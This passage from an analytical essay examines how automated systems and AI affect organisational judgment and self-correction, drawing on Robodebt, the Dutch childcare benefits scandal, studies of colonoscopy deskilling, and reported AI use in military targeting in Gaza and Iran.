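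Software also makes some injustices easier to prove. An auditor can run the same file through a program twice, changing only the applicant's sex, but can't do that with an official who remembers the first file. The reply to Vredenburgh is therefore strong where the relevant facts are few and known in advance, but weaker elsewhere, because there is no merit in consistently ignoring a good reason. In a separate article, *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice*, Vredenburgh (2023) argues that it would be morally desirable for bureaucrats to have more scope to act on their own purposes than the political philosopher Chiara Cordelli would allow. Some will use that scope badly, so an agency that grants it also needs a way to check how they use it.

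### Robodebt and the arithmetic of averaging

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated system known as Robodebt to claim back welfare payments. Robodebt applied a fixed rule and used no machine learning. It is still relevant because it removed caseworkers' judgment on a very large scale, and because a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), documented the consequences in detail.

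Australian law sets income support by the fortnight, according to what a person earned in that fortnight. The tax office knew only what employers had reported, often for the whole year. The inquiry's overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, describes how the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, bridged the gap:

1. The system compared the employer's figure with the income the recipient had declared.
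2. If the two differed, the department told the recipient to go online and explain.
3. If the recipient did not reply, failed to explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the period.
4. If the averaged income in any fortnight was too high for the benefit the person had received, the system raised a debt. The department could add a 10% penalty.

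In a simplified example, a man earns A$26,000 in a year by working full-time for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. He is unemployed for the other 13 and claims benefit only then. The full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and the department deducts 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
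| Benefit paid | none claimed | A$500 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | – | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | – | A$450 |

The man declared his income truthfully and owes nothing. The system bills him for 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, and the penalty raises the total to A$6,435.

Averaging does not harm people who earn the same amount every fortnight. When earnings vary, the annual total is still correct if they stay within the range where each extra dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. Averaging most harms people who move between full-time work and no work, whom fortnightly assessment is meant to protect. Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, says in the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023) that the department's data showed that only 7% of its clients had stable fortnightly earnings.

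Officials had compared tax and welfare records for years before Robodebt, but a mismatch led only to an investigation. Each year, staff picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for details. They seldom used averaging, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement. Robodebt set out to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, and from September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week.

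It also reversed the burden of proof. Recipients had to document earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Some letters went to old addresses. By late January 2017, 76% of the people the online system had dealt with had debts based on averaging, 99,404 people in all. Carney puts the final count at 794,000 unlawful debts against about 526,000 people.

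### The warnings

Many people noticed. The table draws on the inquiry's overview and on an official summary of its report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. "Social Services" is the department responsible for welfare policy and law, and "Human Services" is the department that ran the scheme.

| When | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services lawyers advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law. Human Services' own analysis shows that over 95% of averaged debts differ from the manual figure. | Human Services takes the references to averaging out of the proposal. Cabinet reads that the way officials assess income will not change. |
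| 2015 | In a pilot, about 60% of people do not respond. | A manager stops the written briefing to the department's head. |
| 2016–17 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, tells her supervisor, a help desk, her director and finally the department's head that staff lack the information to check debts. | The inquiry finds that the head did not engage with her concerns. |
| January 2017 | The department's acting head asks for legal advice on averaging. | Staff drop the work. The inquiry finds that the head told them to. |
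| Early 2017 | Consultants from PwC prepare a critical report. | The department never takes delivery of it. |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice finds averaging impermissible. | Nobody has the draft finalised or acts on it. |

Formal external checks also failed to stop income averaging. Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and on 8 March 2017 one of its members ruled averaging unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. Similar rulings followed. The law required officials to pay due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, but Human Services followed the tribunal's orders for each successful applicant and kept averaging everyone else's income. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the inquiry found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions".

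The department could have appealed rulings it thought were wrong. But the tribunal did not publish first-tier rulings, and an appeal to the second tier would have made the dispute public. Carney counts 220 rulings against the scheme and no appeals. He also calculates that the tribunal dealt with only about five in every 10,000 Robodebts.

The manager of the appeals branch had not read the March decision. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports her explanation that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions that the tribunal made each year. That is a reasonable point in general, though AI has since weakened it, because a language model could quickly sort 13,000 rulings by their reasoning. But better reading would not have been enough, because a summary of Robodebt cases that reached the department's chief lawyer in May 2017 already listed this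 ruling and stated that there were no grounds for appeal.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry in early 2017. Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice from him, then gave it to him along with a false account of how Human Services had since changed the scheme. In his April report, he stated that the system's rules accurately captured the legal requirements. Ministers cited the report in response to critics for the next two years.

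The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who died by suicide after the department raised alleged debts against them. Some of the deaths led to an internal review of the person's case, but none led to a review of the scheme.

Two court cases in 2019 finally ended it. In the first, government lawyers advised that the debt had no legal basis, and the department recalculated it to zero, hoping to avoid a judgment. The department also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. In November the government settled the second case, the court declared the method insufficient, and the minister announced that the department would stop relying on averaging alone.

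### Whether the software or the managers disabled the agency

Robodebt first damaged the agency's ability to notice the particulars of a case, and the software contributed to this loss. A compliance officer who rang an employer might learn that a job had lasted three months, whereas the online form often only asked people to confirm a figure, without explaining how it would be used.

Yet the organisation's lawyers, a front-line officer, welfare groups and tribunal members all told it what was wrong, most of them by the middle of 2017. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the agency had enough receptivity, spread among many people, but very little reactivity, because those who recognised the reasons lacked the power to stop the scheme and their superiors did not want to hear them. Self-correction failed because the department, when a tribunal made it correct a debt, treated that correction as the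 end of the matter.

The scheme also does badly on the second test, which is whether an organisation's judgments are its own. Cabinet approved a proposal that concealed the method it depended on. Its members supposedly weighed the policy, but they relied on a false premise that came from officials rather than a model.

Managers chose the averaging rule and disabled the means of correcting it, and people applying the rule by hand produced the same kind of debt as the software. In 2015, before the online system existed, the department ran a manual version of the programme in which staff sharply increased their use of averaging. In 2017 the minister put a manual step back in front of the averaging, and the scheme lasted more than two years after that. When the website failed to cope, the department brought in large numbers of temporary workers, who kept the scheme going.

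Automation still mattered because it let the department send as many letters in a week as staff had once reviewed files in a year, and each review had given an official a chance to object. It also made the scheme attractive, since most of the A$1.7 billion that the budget package was supposed to save depended on keeping staff out of the process. The nickname "Robodebt" is also a small ethics sink, because it directs blame at a robot instead of the people responsible for the scheme.

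One advantage of a fixed rule is that critics can identify its flaws. Welfare groups worked out the flaw in averaging within months and explained it in a letter to the minister. The letter did little good, which suggests that understanding a system is of limited use unless somebody has to answer the criticism.

### Refunds, findings and compensation

In 2020 the government announced that it would refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel the debts, which totalled A$1.751 billion. In 2023 the Royal Commission made recommendations that corresponded closely to the failures. It called for a way for front-line staff to report problems, a system for identifying important tribunal rulings, publication of those rulings, and a body with the power to audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations in full or in principle. According to Carney, the exception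 was a proposal to stop officials from keeping documents secret merely by classing them as Cabinet papers.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people the inquiry had referred to it. It found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading Social Services while the proposal was being prepared and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four of corruption, including the head of Human Services and the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet. The Commission did not refer the two officials to prosecutors, because their key admissions were not admissible in a criminal trial.

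In June 2026 a federal judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 robodebt victims, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above what the budget package was meant to save. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that ministers then proposed a law to exclude the payments from income tests. Without it, compensation for miscalculated income might have counted as income and reduced some victims' benefits. This time, officials considered how a general rule would affect a particular group before the money went out.

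Whether this counts as self-correction depends on which group agent we mean. The department did not correct itself, but the Australian state arguably did, over nearly a decade, through its courts, an election and a public inquiry. Carney believes the reforms guarantee against another Robodebt. Holmes was less confident, and thought the public service would resist another such scheme only if those in power wanted it to, since they shape its culture. Her caution seems justified, since most of the safeguards that failed already existed on paper.

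### What a risk model added in the Netherlands

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal resembles Robodebt. Over more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and often reclaimed a whole year's benefit because of a small mistake or a missing document. It argued that the law required this, and the country's highest administrative court agreed until 2019. In a 2017 memo, one of the authority's legal advisers wrote that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her managers set the memo aside. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

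In 2013 the authority began using a risk-classification model, which applied machine learning to past cases to score applications for the likelihood of errors. Staff examined the applications with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International investigated the model in 2021 and reported that officials who received a high-scoring file did not learn why it had scored high.

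The model influenced who suffered under the harsh rule, though it was not the source of that rule. It also damaged discretion in a way that Robodebt did not. An official who reads a reason such as "no payslip for March" can judge it a poor one, but if she sees only a high score, she has no reason to assess and may search the file until she finds a fault that seems to justify the score. Parents were in a worse position still, because nobody could show them the calculation they needed to refute.

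Checks guided by a model of this kind can also appear to confirm its predictions. Suppose two groups of parents make mistakes equally often, in 10% of applications, and staff check 300 files from the first group and 100 from the second. They will find 30 mistakes in the first group and 10 in the second. A model that learns from the number of mistakes found, without allowing for the number of files checked, will rate the first group as riskier and send staff even more files from that group. An agency that retrains its model on such results may believe it is learning from experience when it is only repeating its earlier choices about whom to check.

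### Software that looks for the agency's own errors

The US Social Security Administration uses software to check its own draft decisions. Its judges decide hundreds of thousands of disability appeals a year, and judges with similar caseloads have granted benefits at very different rates. Lawyers in its appeals division began to record in a structured form why they sent decisions back. One of them, Kurt Glaze, then developed a tool called Insight, which reads a draft decision and marks about 30 kinds of possible error. For example, it might flag a draft in which the writer describes a claimant as unable to stand for long and then concludes that she could do a job that involves standing all day. The judge or the staff member who wrote the draft decides how to respond to each flag.

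Insight is used only to give advice at the reviewing step. It gives users a reason they can check against the page, which the Dutch officials did not get from a score. Its developers have reported gains in speed and quality, though they were assessing their own work. The tool is better at finding contradictions than injustice. For example, if a judge never asked about the claimant's worst symptoms, the draft may be wrong even though it is coherent.

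Amsterdam is the best-documented recent case of an agency testing a risk model and then abandoning it. The city wanted its system, Smart Check, to select welfare applications for closer review without repeating the national scandal. In 2025 Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw* published an investigation based on the city's records and data. The first version of the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers reweighted the training data, which largely removed that bias, and the city piloted the model on real applications. In the pilot, the model showed new biases against Dutch nationals and women, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city ended the pilot.

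A panel representing welfare recipients had opposed the project on principle, because it started from suspicion of the people it was supposed to serve. Neither the pilot's results nor a more accurate model could have answered that objection. On accuracy and bias, however, the city had noticed a problem, checked for it again after the repair, and acted on what it found. It could judge the model against caseworkers' decisions because it still employed caseworkers to make them.

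## Self-correction and organisational learning

Amsterdam could drop its risk model without admitting that it had been wrong to want one. An organisation corrects itself more deeply when it finds fault with one of its own rules or aims and changes it. Toni Erskine, a professor of international politics, and Jenny Davis, a sociologist, argue that AI could gradually weaken organisations' capacity to do this. They write about states deciding whether to go to war, but most of their reasoning applies to other organisations.

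### Learning that outlasts the staff

According to Erskine and Davis, people learn when they reflect on their actions and the results in a way that lastingly changes how they behave. An organisation can do the same by first deliberating about its past conduct and committing itself to change, and then reforming its rules, procedures or culture so that its future conduct differs whatever its individual members come to think. The rent agency learns in this sense when it rewrites the deadline for payslips. It does not learn if each caseworker only resolves privately to go easy on people just out of hospital, because those resolutions would be lost when the caseworkers left.

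Erskine and Davis's example is Britain's inquiry into the Iraq War. Critics condemned the United Kingdom for joining the invasion of March 2003. In 2009 the prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced a public inquiry under Sir John Chilcot, which reported in 2016. It found that the government had not exhausted the peaceful alternatives and that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat, and it drew general lessons for how ministers make such decisions together. In 2017 the National Security Adviser described the government's work since then on the flow of information and advice, the culture of the national security staff, and ways to review a strategy when things go wrong. This was the government's account of its own progress. Erskine and Davis claim only that the state went through both stages, not that the reforms will prevent another such war.

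An organisation that learns may still review what it did, conclude that it was right, and defend it against critics. Erskine and Davis make the modest claim that a state must be able to learn to adopt new international norms, though a state with this capacity may still reject them.

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished two depths of learning. A thermostat that turns on the heating whenever a room falls below 20 degrees does *single-loop learning*, because it corrects the deviation without changing the setting. *Double-loop learning* also involves questioning whether 20 degrees is the right setting. The department behind Robodebt did only single-loop learning when it corrected debts one appeal at a time.

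Argyris (1982) observed that organisations usually correct an error if they can do so without questioning their objectives or anyone's competence or loyalty, but find it much harder otherwise. Most create systems that suppress double-loop inquiry, often without realising it, and even a well-designed information system can hardly overcome this. AI may therefore harm a capacity for self-correction that was often already weak.

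### Four obstacles

Erskine and Davis do not picture an AI general whom ministers can invite to a meeting or leave outside. They expect many systems, built into the procedures of ministries, armed forces and legislatures, each feeding its output into the next stage of the decision. They call this "Borgs in the org", after the part-machine species of science fiction. People still make the final decision, and Erskine and Davis grant that the state will become better at processing information. But they propose four ways in which it may become worse at learning, and they call the result *institutional atrophy*, a gradual weakening through disuse and neglect. (Erskine has also argued that AI may make leaders feel less responsible for a war and too certain of their forecasts.)

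The argument comes from a project funded by Australia's Department of Defence. Erskine (2025) set out policy recommendations for the project in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*. Erskine and Davis propose institutional atrophy as a risk for later research to test. They have not measured it in any state, so for now the case for each obstacle rests on reasoning alone.

*Disrupted deliberative structures.* When AI changes how information moves through an organisation, it can break chains of command, lines of accountability and the habits of review that went with them. Representatives of Rhombus Power, a consultancy that sells AI for national security, welcome the change and have urged the US government to reorganise processes "designed around the inputs of human beings". This looks like the weakest of the obstacles Erskine and Davis describe. They accept that the disruption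 may be temporary, and structural reform is one of their own two stages of learning, so any organisation that learns will disrupt its structures. The old structure may also have kept a warning from reaching anyone who could act on it.

Lasting harm is more likely when managers redesign how decisions are made but forget about how they are reviewed. Suppose the rent agency's caseworkers used to meet on Fridays to discuss hard cases. Software now handles most of those cases, so the manager cancels the meeting, and nobody notices that the caseworkers also used it to compare notes about hospital patients.

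*Obscured decision processes.* A state cannot learn from a decision if it cannot find out how the decision was made. Machine-learned systems leave records, but Erskine and Davis call these "a veneer of access covering structural obscurity", because a record of the output does not explain it. They add that governments already keep such decisions secret. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls this a "double black box", an opaque system inside a closed institution.

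In one respect, a model can be easier to examine afterwards than a person's memory. Suppose a warning system put the chance of an attack at 80%, and the government struck first. Ten years later, an inquiry learns that one informant was lying. If the government kept the model and its inputs, investigators can delete the informant's report and run the model again. If the figure falls to 30%, they will know how much the warning depended on him, even if nobody can explain how the model's millions of parameters produced either figure. But if they ask the minister whether she would have backed the strike without that report, she has to answer knowing how the war turned out. Rerunning the model is in effect a way to test Fischer and Ravizza's question of whether the result would have been different given different reasons.

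An inquiry can rerun the model only if somebody planned for it. The government needs the exact version of the model, the instructions it received and the documents it consulted, and the supplier may have withdrawn that version years before. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so investigators would have to run it many times and compare how often each answer appears. Even a perfect rerun would not explain why ministers trusted the 80% figure. Still, much of the difficulty lies in record-keeping and contracts. A well-archived model can be easier to review than a cabinet meeting, but an inquiry would learn less from an unarchived one than from a forgetful witness, whom it can at least question.

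*Institutional automation bias.* Erskine and Davis extend automation bias from people to whole organisations. In the weaker of their two versions, many individuals defer to computer output, and their deference compounds as an analysis moves up the hierarchy. For example, if three layers of officials each catch half of the false alarms that reach them, 12.5% get through to the minister (0.5³). If deference lowers that share to a fifth, 51.2% get through (0.8³).

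In the stronger version, deference becomes part of the procedures themselves. An organisation allows less time for checking a system's output, staff come to see the checks as redundant, and eventually somebody removes them. This is the most convincing of the four obstacles because it doesn't require anyone to be foolish. When a system errs once in a hundred cases and each check takes an hour, staff spend a hundred hours on average to find one mistake, and managers reviewing efficiency will reasonably question the checks. If conditions later change and the system starts to err once in ten cases, the organisation no longer has the check that would have revealed the change.

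Such changes are common and are known as *model drift*. *Fading Memories* (Gerlach and Lange, 2026) contrasts machine learning with older rule-based software, which stores an organisation's knowledge in a stable form. A learned model depends on historical data and gradually stops matching current conditions, so people have to repair it repeatedly. An organisation that has abolished its checks will discover late that its model needs repair. However, procedures can protect checks as well as remove them, and software can do some of the checking, as it does on draft decisions at the US Social Security Administration.

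Organisations already resist change, which gives them some stability as members come and go. Erskine and Davis think machine learning magnifies this institutional conservatism. A model is trained on records of what people did and valued in the past, and its output for present cases is based on them, so courses of action without a precedent become "algorithmically invisible".

This is no longer tenable as a claim about AI in general. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of two standard assumptions about how hard certain computing problems are. An Anthropic model had produced the proof, which they simplified and strengthened. The model did so even though its training data came from a world in which experts relied on those assumptions.

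Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, though. A system can try many strange ideas because a proof can be checked and the failures discarded, whereas a government that invades a country cannot check what would have happened if it had not. The question was also set in advance, and finding a surprising answer to it is different from noticing that an organisation has been asking the wrong question.

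Erskine and Davis mainly have in mind systems that predict and diagnose, and their argument is stronger for those than for language models. A score trained on old rent claims has no relevant data when a new kind of insecure job appears. A language model could describe the new job's problems and suggest a rule no agency has tried, but the agency would have to ask it to and then be willing to change its existing rule.

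### Learning from people who disagree

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguishes *exploration*, which includes search, experiment and play, from *exploitation*, which is refining and using what an organisation already knows. The two compete for the same money and time. Exploitation brings returns sooner and more reliably, and those returns improve with practice, so an organisation that learns from its results tends to explore less and less. March thought this could be effective in the short run but self-destructive in the long run.

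March also built a simple simulation of 50 people and an "organisational code", the organisation's official stock of beliefs. Reality consists of 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. Each person, like the code, holds the right belief, the wrong one or none about each fact. In every round two things happen:

- A person who disagrees with the code on some point adopts its belief with probability *p*₁, the speed of socialisation.
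- The code adjusts towards the majority view of the people who know more than it does. If *k* more of them disagree with it than agree, it keeps its old belief with probability (1 − *p*₂)*ᵏ*, where *p*₂ measures how readily it learns.

The toymaker's manual might wrongly describe a bear's glass eyes as secure, while five employees know more about toys than the manual contains. If four of them believe that the eyes come loose and one believes the manual, *k* is 3, and with a *p*₂ of 0.5 the manual has an 87.5% chance of changing in that round. But if two of the four had already accepted the manual's claim about the eyes, while still knowing more than it contains on other points, three of the five would agree with the manual and the error would remain.

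Each new employee gains by adopting the organisation's official beliefs, which are usually better than the average person's. But the organisation loses, because it can learn only from people whose beliefs differ from its own. March found that organisations therefore ended up knowing most when they learned quickly from employees who were slow to adopt the official beliefs.

AI could raise either number. A chatbot that answers every question from the official manual would speed up socialisation, and the packers might stop trusting their doubts before anyone recorded them. A system that read the packers' notes and reported that six of them had mentioned loose eyes would speed up corrections to the manual. The same language model could do both jobs, with opposite effects on what the toymaker eventually knows. Nobody in the simulation observes reality directly, so it leaves out the protection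 that comes from first-hand evidence. A packer who has pulled off a toy's eye with her thumb will be harder to persuade that the eyes are secure.

Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022), in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, similarly propose, on theoretical grounds, that when machine learning replaces human judgment, an organisation's routines become less diverse and it loses knowledge of causes and context. The organisation then focuses too much on what is near at hand, which researchers call the myopia of learning. Balasubramanian (2024), in *AI and Machine Learning*, gives the example of a firm choosing the best five of 100 job applicants. Software can do this in seconds, but it may pass over an excellent candidate who does not fit the statistical model.

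The firm will have trouble discovering that mistake, because it sees only how the people it hired turned out. Ten managers with different tastes would hire some unusual candidates between them, partly by accident, and so find out whether the usual criteria were any good. The firm could learn the same thing by deliberately hiring a few people the model ranks low, but it would have to accept some worse hires in the short run, and March expected organisations to avoid that sort of short-term loss. Balasubramanian concedes that the research did not consider generative AI, which might absorb more of what people know.

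Simulations that add machines to March's model give more hopeful results. Timo Sturm and colleagues introduced machine-learning agents. According to CoMSES Net, an online library of simulation models, these agents take in knowledge from people, learn independently and continually add what they learn to the organisation's knowledge. The researchers examined how much exploring people still needed to do, what happened when people adjusted the machines, and how the organisation fared in a turbulent environment.

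Sturm (2023) reports in *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance* that machines could take over some of the exploration, which freed people from having to pursue unorthodox ideas themselves. Human adjustments to the machines mostly helped, but under some conditions they helped less or did harm. Relying on what the machines had learned could also help an organisation keep up with a turbulent environment. In later simulations, Hendriks, Sturm and colleagues found that organisations performed best when people and AI assistants influenced each other's learning equally.

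The one real case alongside the simulations comes from Sturm, who analysed the records of a group of human traders working with a trading system that learned by trial and error. The traders and the system seem to have improved each other, and together they outperformed either alone.

These results count against the idea that machine learning must impoverish an organisation. The effect depends largely on whether the machine adds something new or only repeats the official view faster. But trading has a clear measure of success, and March's model assumes that every question has a right answer, so neither can represent double-loop learning about values. A toymaker whose beliefs matched reality on all 30 points would know exactly how many bears lose their eyes, and might still recall them only when a recall costs less than the lawsuits.

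### Whether people keep the skill to check

An organisation can repair a drifting model only if it has people who can tell that the model has gone wrong. If using AI erodes their skill, the organisation may lose the ability to notice errors while its ordinary output still looks fine. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

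Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. The software was then active on some days and inactive on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before its introduction with those done on inactive days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, when the doctors were getting used to the tool. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

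Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, working without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for age and sex. Detection fell at all four centres.

On days when the AI was active, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. Comparing only the active and inactive days would suggest that the software raised detection by about three percentage points, but the doctors' detection rate had been higher before the AI was introduced than on either kind of day. The difference between the earlier rate and the rate with AI was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of AI in this way, because their doctors were already using it on other patients.

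The study cannot establish that AI caused the decline. It compared different patients in different months. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Hurried doctors may miss more, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, as would be expected if those early rates were partly luck. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

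*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), reports a larger Norwegian trial that found no such loss. Its 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial counted examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Detection of these polyps is easier to record than adenoma detection but less well validated as a measure of quality.

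| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI clearly helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group was significantly better or worse after losing AI than before getting it. But three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change. The less experienced doctors were also gaining ordinary experience throughout, which might have hidden some loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same difficulty about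 a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unassisted detection did not decline after AI was introduced.

The Norwegian trial is not a strict replication, because the Polish doctors were still switching between AI and unaided work when researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the tool is gone. That would be better news for doctors than for hospitals, which rarely remove a tool for months to let staff recover their skills. A hospital needs its staff to perform well as soon as the software fails or begins to miss things.

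The evidence elsewhere in medicine is thin. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in only one study, the Polish one. A loss of skill among people who regularly use AI is plausible, but its size and duration are not yet known. Such a loss would matter less if the AI were much better than the people and somebody else could check it. But in Poland, the doctors using AI did no better than they had alone.

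The Polish centres could discover the decline only because their software was inactive on some days and they had a record of earlier performance. A hospital that used AI for every patient would have seen a single detection rate and could not have told how well its doctors would do without help. A decline in individual skill, even if real, does not by itself amount to institutional atrophy. To test for that, researchers would have to follow an organisation as it adopts AI and record, for example, how many complaints led to a rule change, how long the change took, and whether it lasted after the people who had asked for it left.

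## AI in military decisions

An army at war can seldom switch off its AI to see how well its people decide without it, as a hospital could for a day, and a government cannot rerun its decision to start a war. States and armed forces can also do far more harm than a hospital, so law and morality place demanding duties of restraint on them. Whether they can still meet those duties when AI does part of the deciding depends a good deal on the type of decision.

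### Two decisions, four duties

Choosing what to attack within a war is mostly the work of officers, who may do it hundreds of times a day. Three duties from the law of armed conflict apply each time:

- *Distinction:* they may attack fighters and military objects but must not target civilians.
- *Proportionality:* they must not attack if the harm they expect to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.
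- *Precaution:* they must do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, for instance by waiting until a street is empty, and must call off an attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

Presidents, cabinets and parliaments decide whether to go to war, and they do so rarely. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. The just war tradition, a centuries-old body of moral thought, adds that war must be a *last resort*, meaning that no less harmful course would achieve the war's legitimate aims.

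Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, criticise scholars and diplomats for concentrating on AI on the battlefield and neglecting AI in the war room, but most of the evidence comes from the battlefield.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's military acknowledges that it uses a system called the Gospel to find targets. In November 2023, a month into the war in Gaza, it said on its website that the system produced targets quickly and made recommendations to human analysts. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had earlier said that the military used to find about 50 targets a year but, with AI, found 100 a day during fighting in Gaza in 2021.

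The claims about a second system, Lavender, are allegations by six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whom the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine interviewed for an investigation published in April 2024. They said that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that it had at one point marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. They also said that the military approved wide use of the lists after a manual check of a sample found that about 10% of those marked had been marked in error. The magazine also reported that staff normally spent only 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was male. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, cites this as a warning of how people become a rubber stamp.

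The military denied the central claim, telling *The Guardian* that it used no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful.

If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on the list. Checking that a target was male would have caught few of these mistakes, because the people the system reportedly confused with militants included police officers, civil defence workers and men who shared a militant's name. The error rate alone does not show that the software was worse than the analysts it assisted, because nobody has published the analysts' error rate. But checking a target's sex does not satisfy the duty of precaution, which requires a feasible check on whether that particular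 man is a fighter.

### Maven and Operation Epic Fury

The main American targeting system, the Maven Smart System, was built by the software company Palantir and grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to label objects in drone video. The system combines satellite images and other intelligence on one screen and helps officers take a target from detection to attack. In February 2024 an official of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that AI had helped to find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. Bloomberg also reported on Army tests in which people recognised a tank correctly 84% of the time. Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in snow. Current systems are probably more accurate.

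In January 2024, OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept its ban on developing weapons. That November, as Erskine and Miller recount, Anthropic made its Claude language models available to American defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon, and Meta offered its Llama models through other contractors. In February 2025, Google withdrew its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

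The largest known test of these tools is Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Central Command said its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed in March that they were using a variety of advanced AI tools to sift through data, and said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. He did not say what each tool did. *The Washington Post* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Maven, with Claude inside it, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. That account remains an allegation, and it does not show that anyone approved a target without checking it.

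On the first day a missile hit a girls' school in the town of Minab, next to an Iranian naval base. Iranian officials said that more than 150 people died. According to *The New York Times*, a preliminary American inquiry found that US forces were responsible and had relied on outdated intelligence that still listed the building as part of the base. The newspaper attributed the error to old data rather than AI. An officer with time to look at a recent photograph might have noticed the school, and so might software that compared every target record with the latest images, but a system that speeds up targeting without either check will also act on old mistakes faster.

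### Seconds per target

The reported figures allow a rough estimate of how much time is left for human judgment.

| Case | Reported pace | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender (alleged) | 20 seconds per person marked | 20 seconds |
| A US Army targeting officer without Maven, as told to Bloomberg | 30 approvals an hour | 2 minutes |
| The same officer with Maven | Up to 80 approvals an hour | 45 seconds |
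| Epic Fury, first day | 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 86 seconds for a single reviewer working round the clock |

The last row is weaker evidence than it seems, because planners had prepared many of the Iranian targets beforehand and a headquarters has many reviewers. A 2024 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that Maven let about 20 people do the targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in the invasion of Iraq. If 20 people were on duty at every moment, they would have 29 minutes of combined working time for each of the 1,000 targets. With 2,000 people, it would be 48 hours. The reduction in staff is impressive, but some of the people removed could have noticed a school among the targets.

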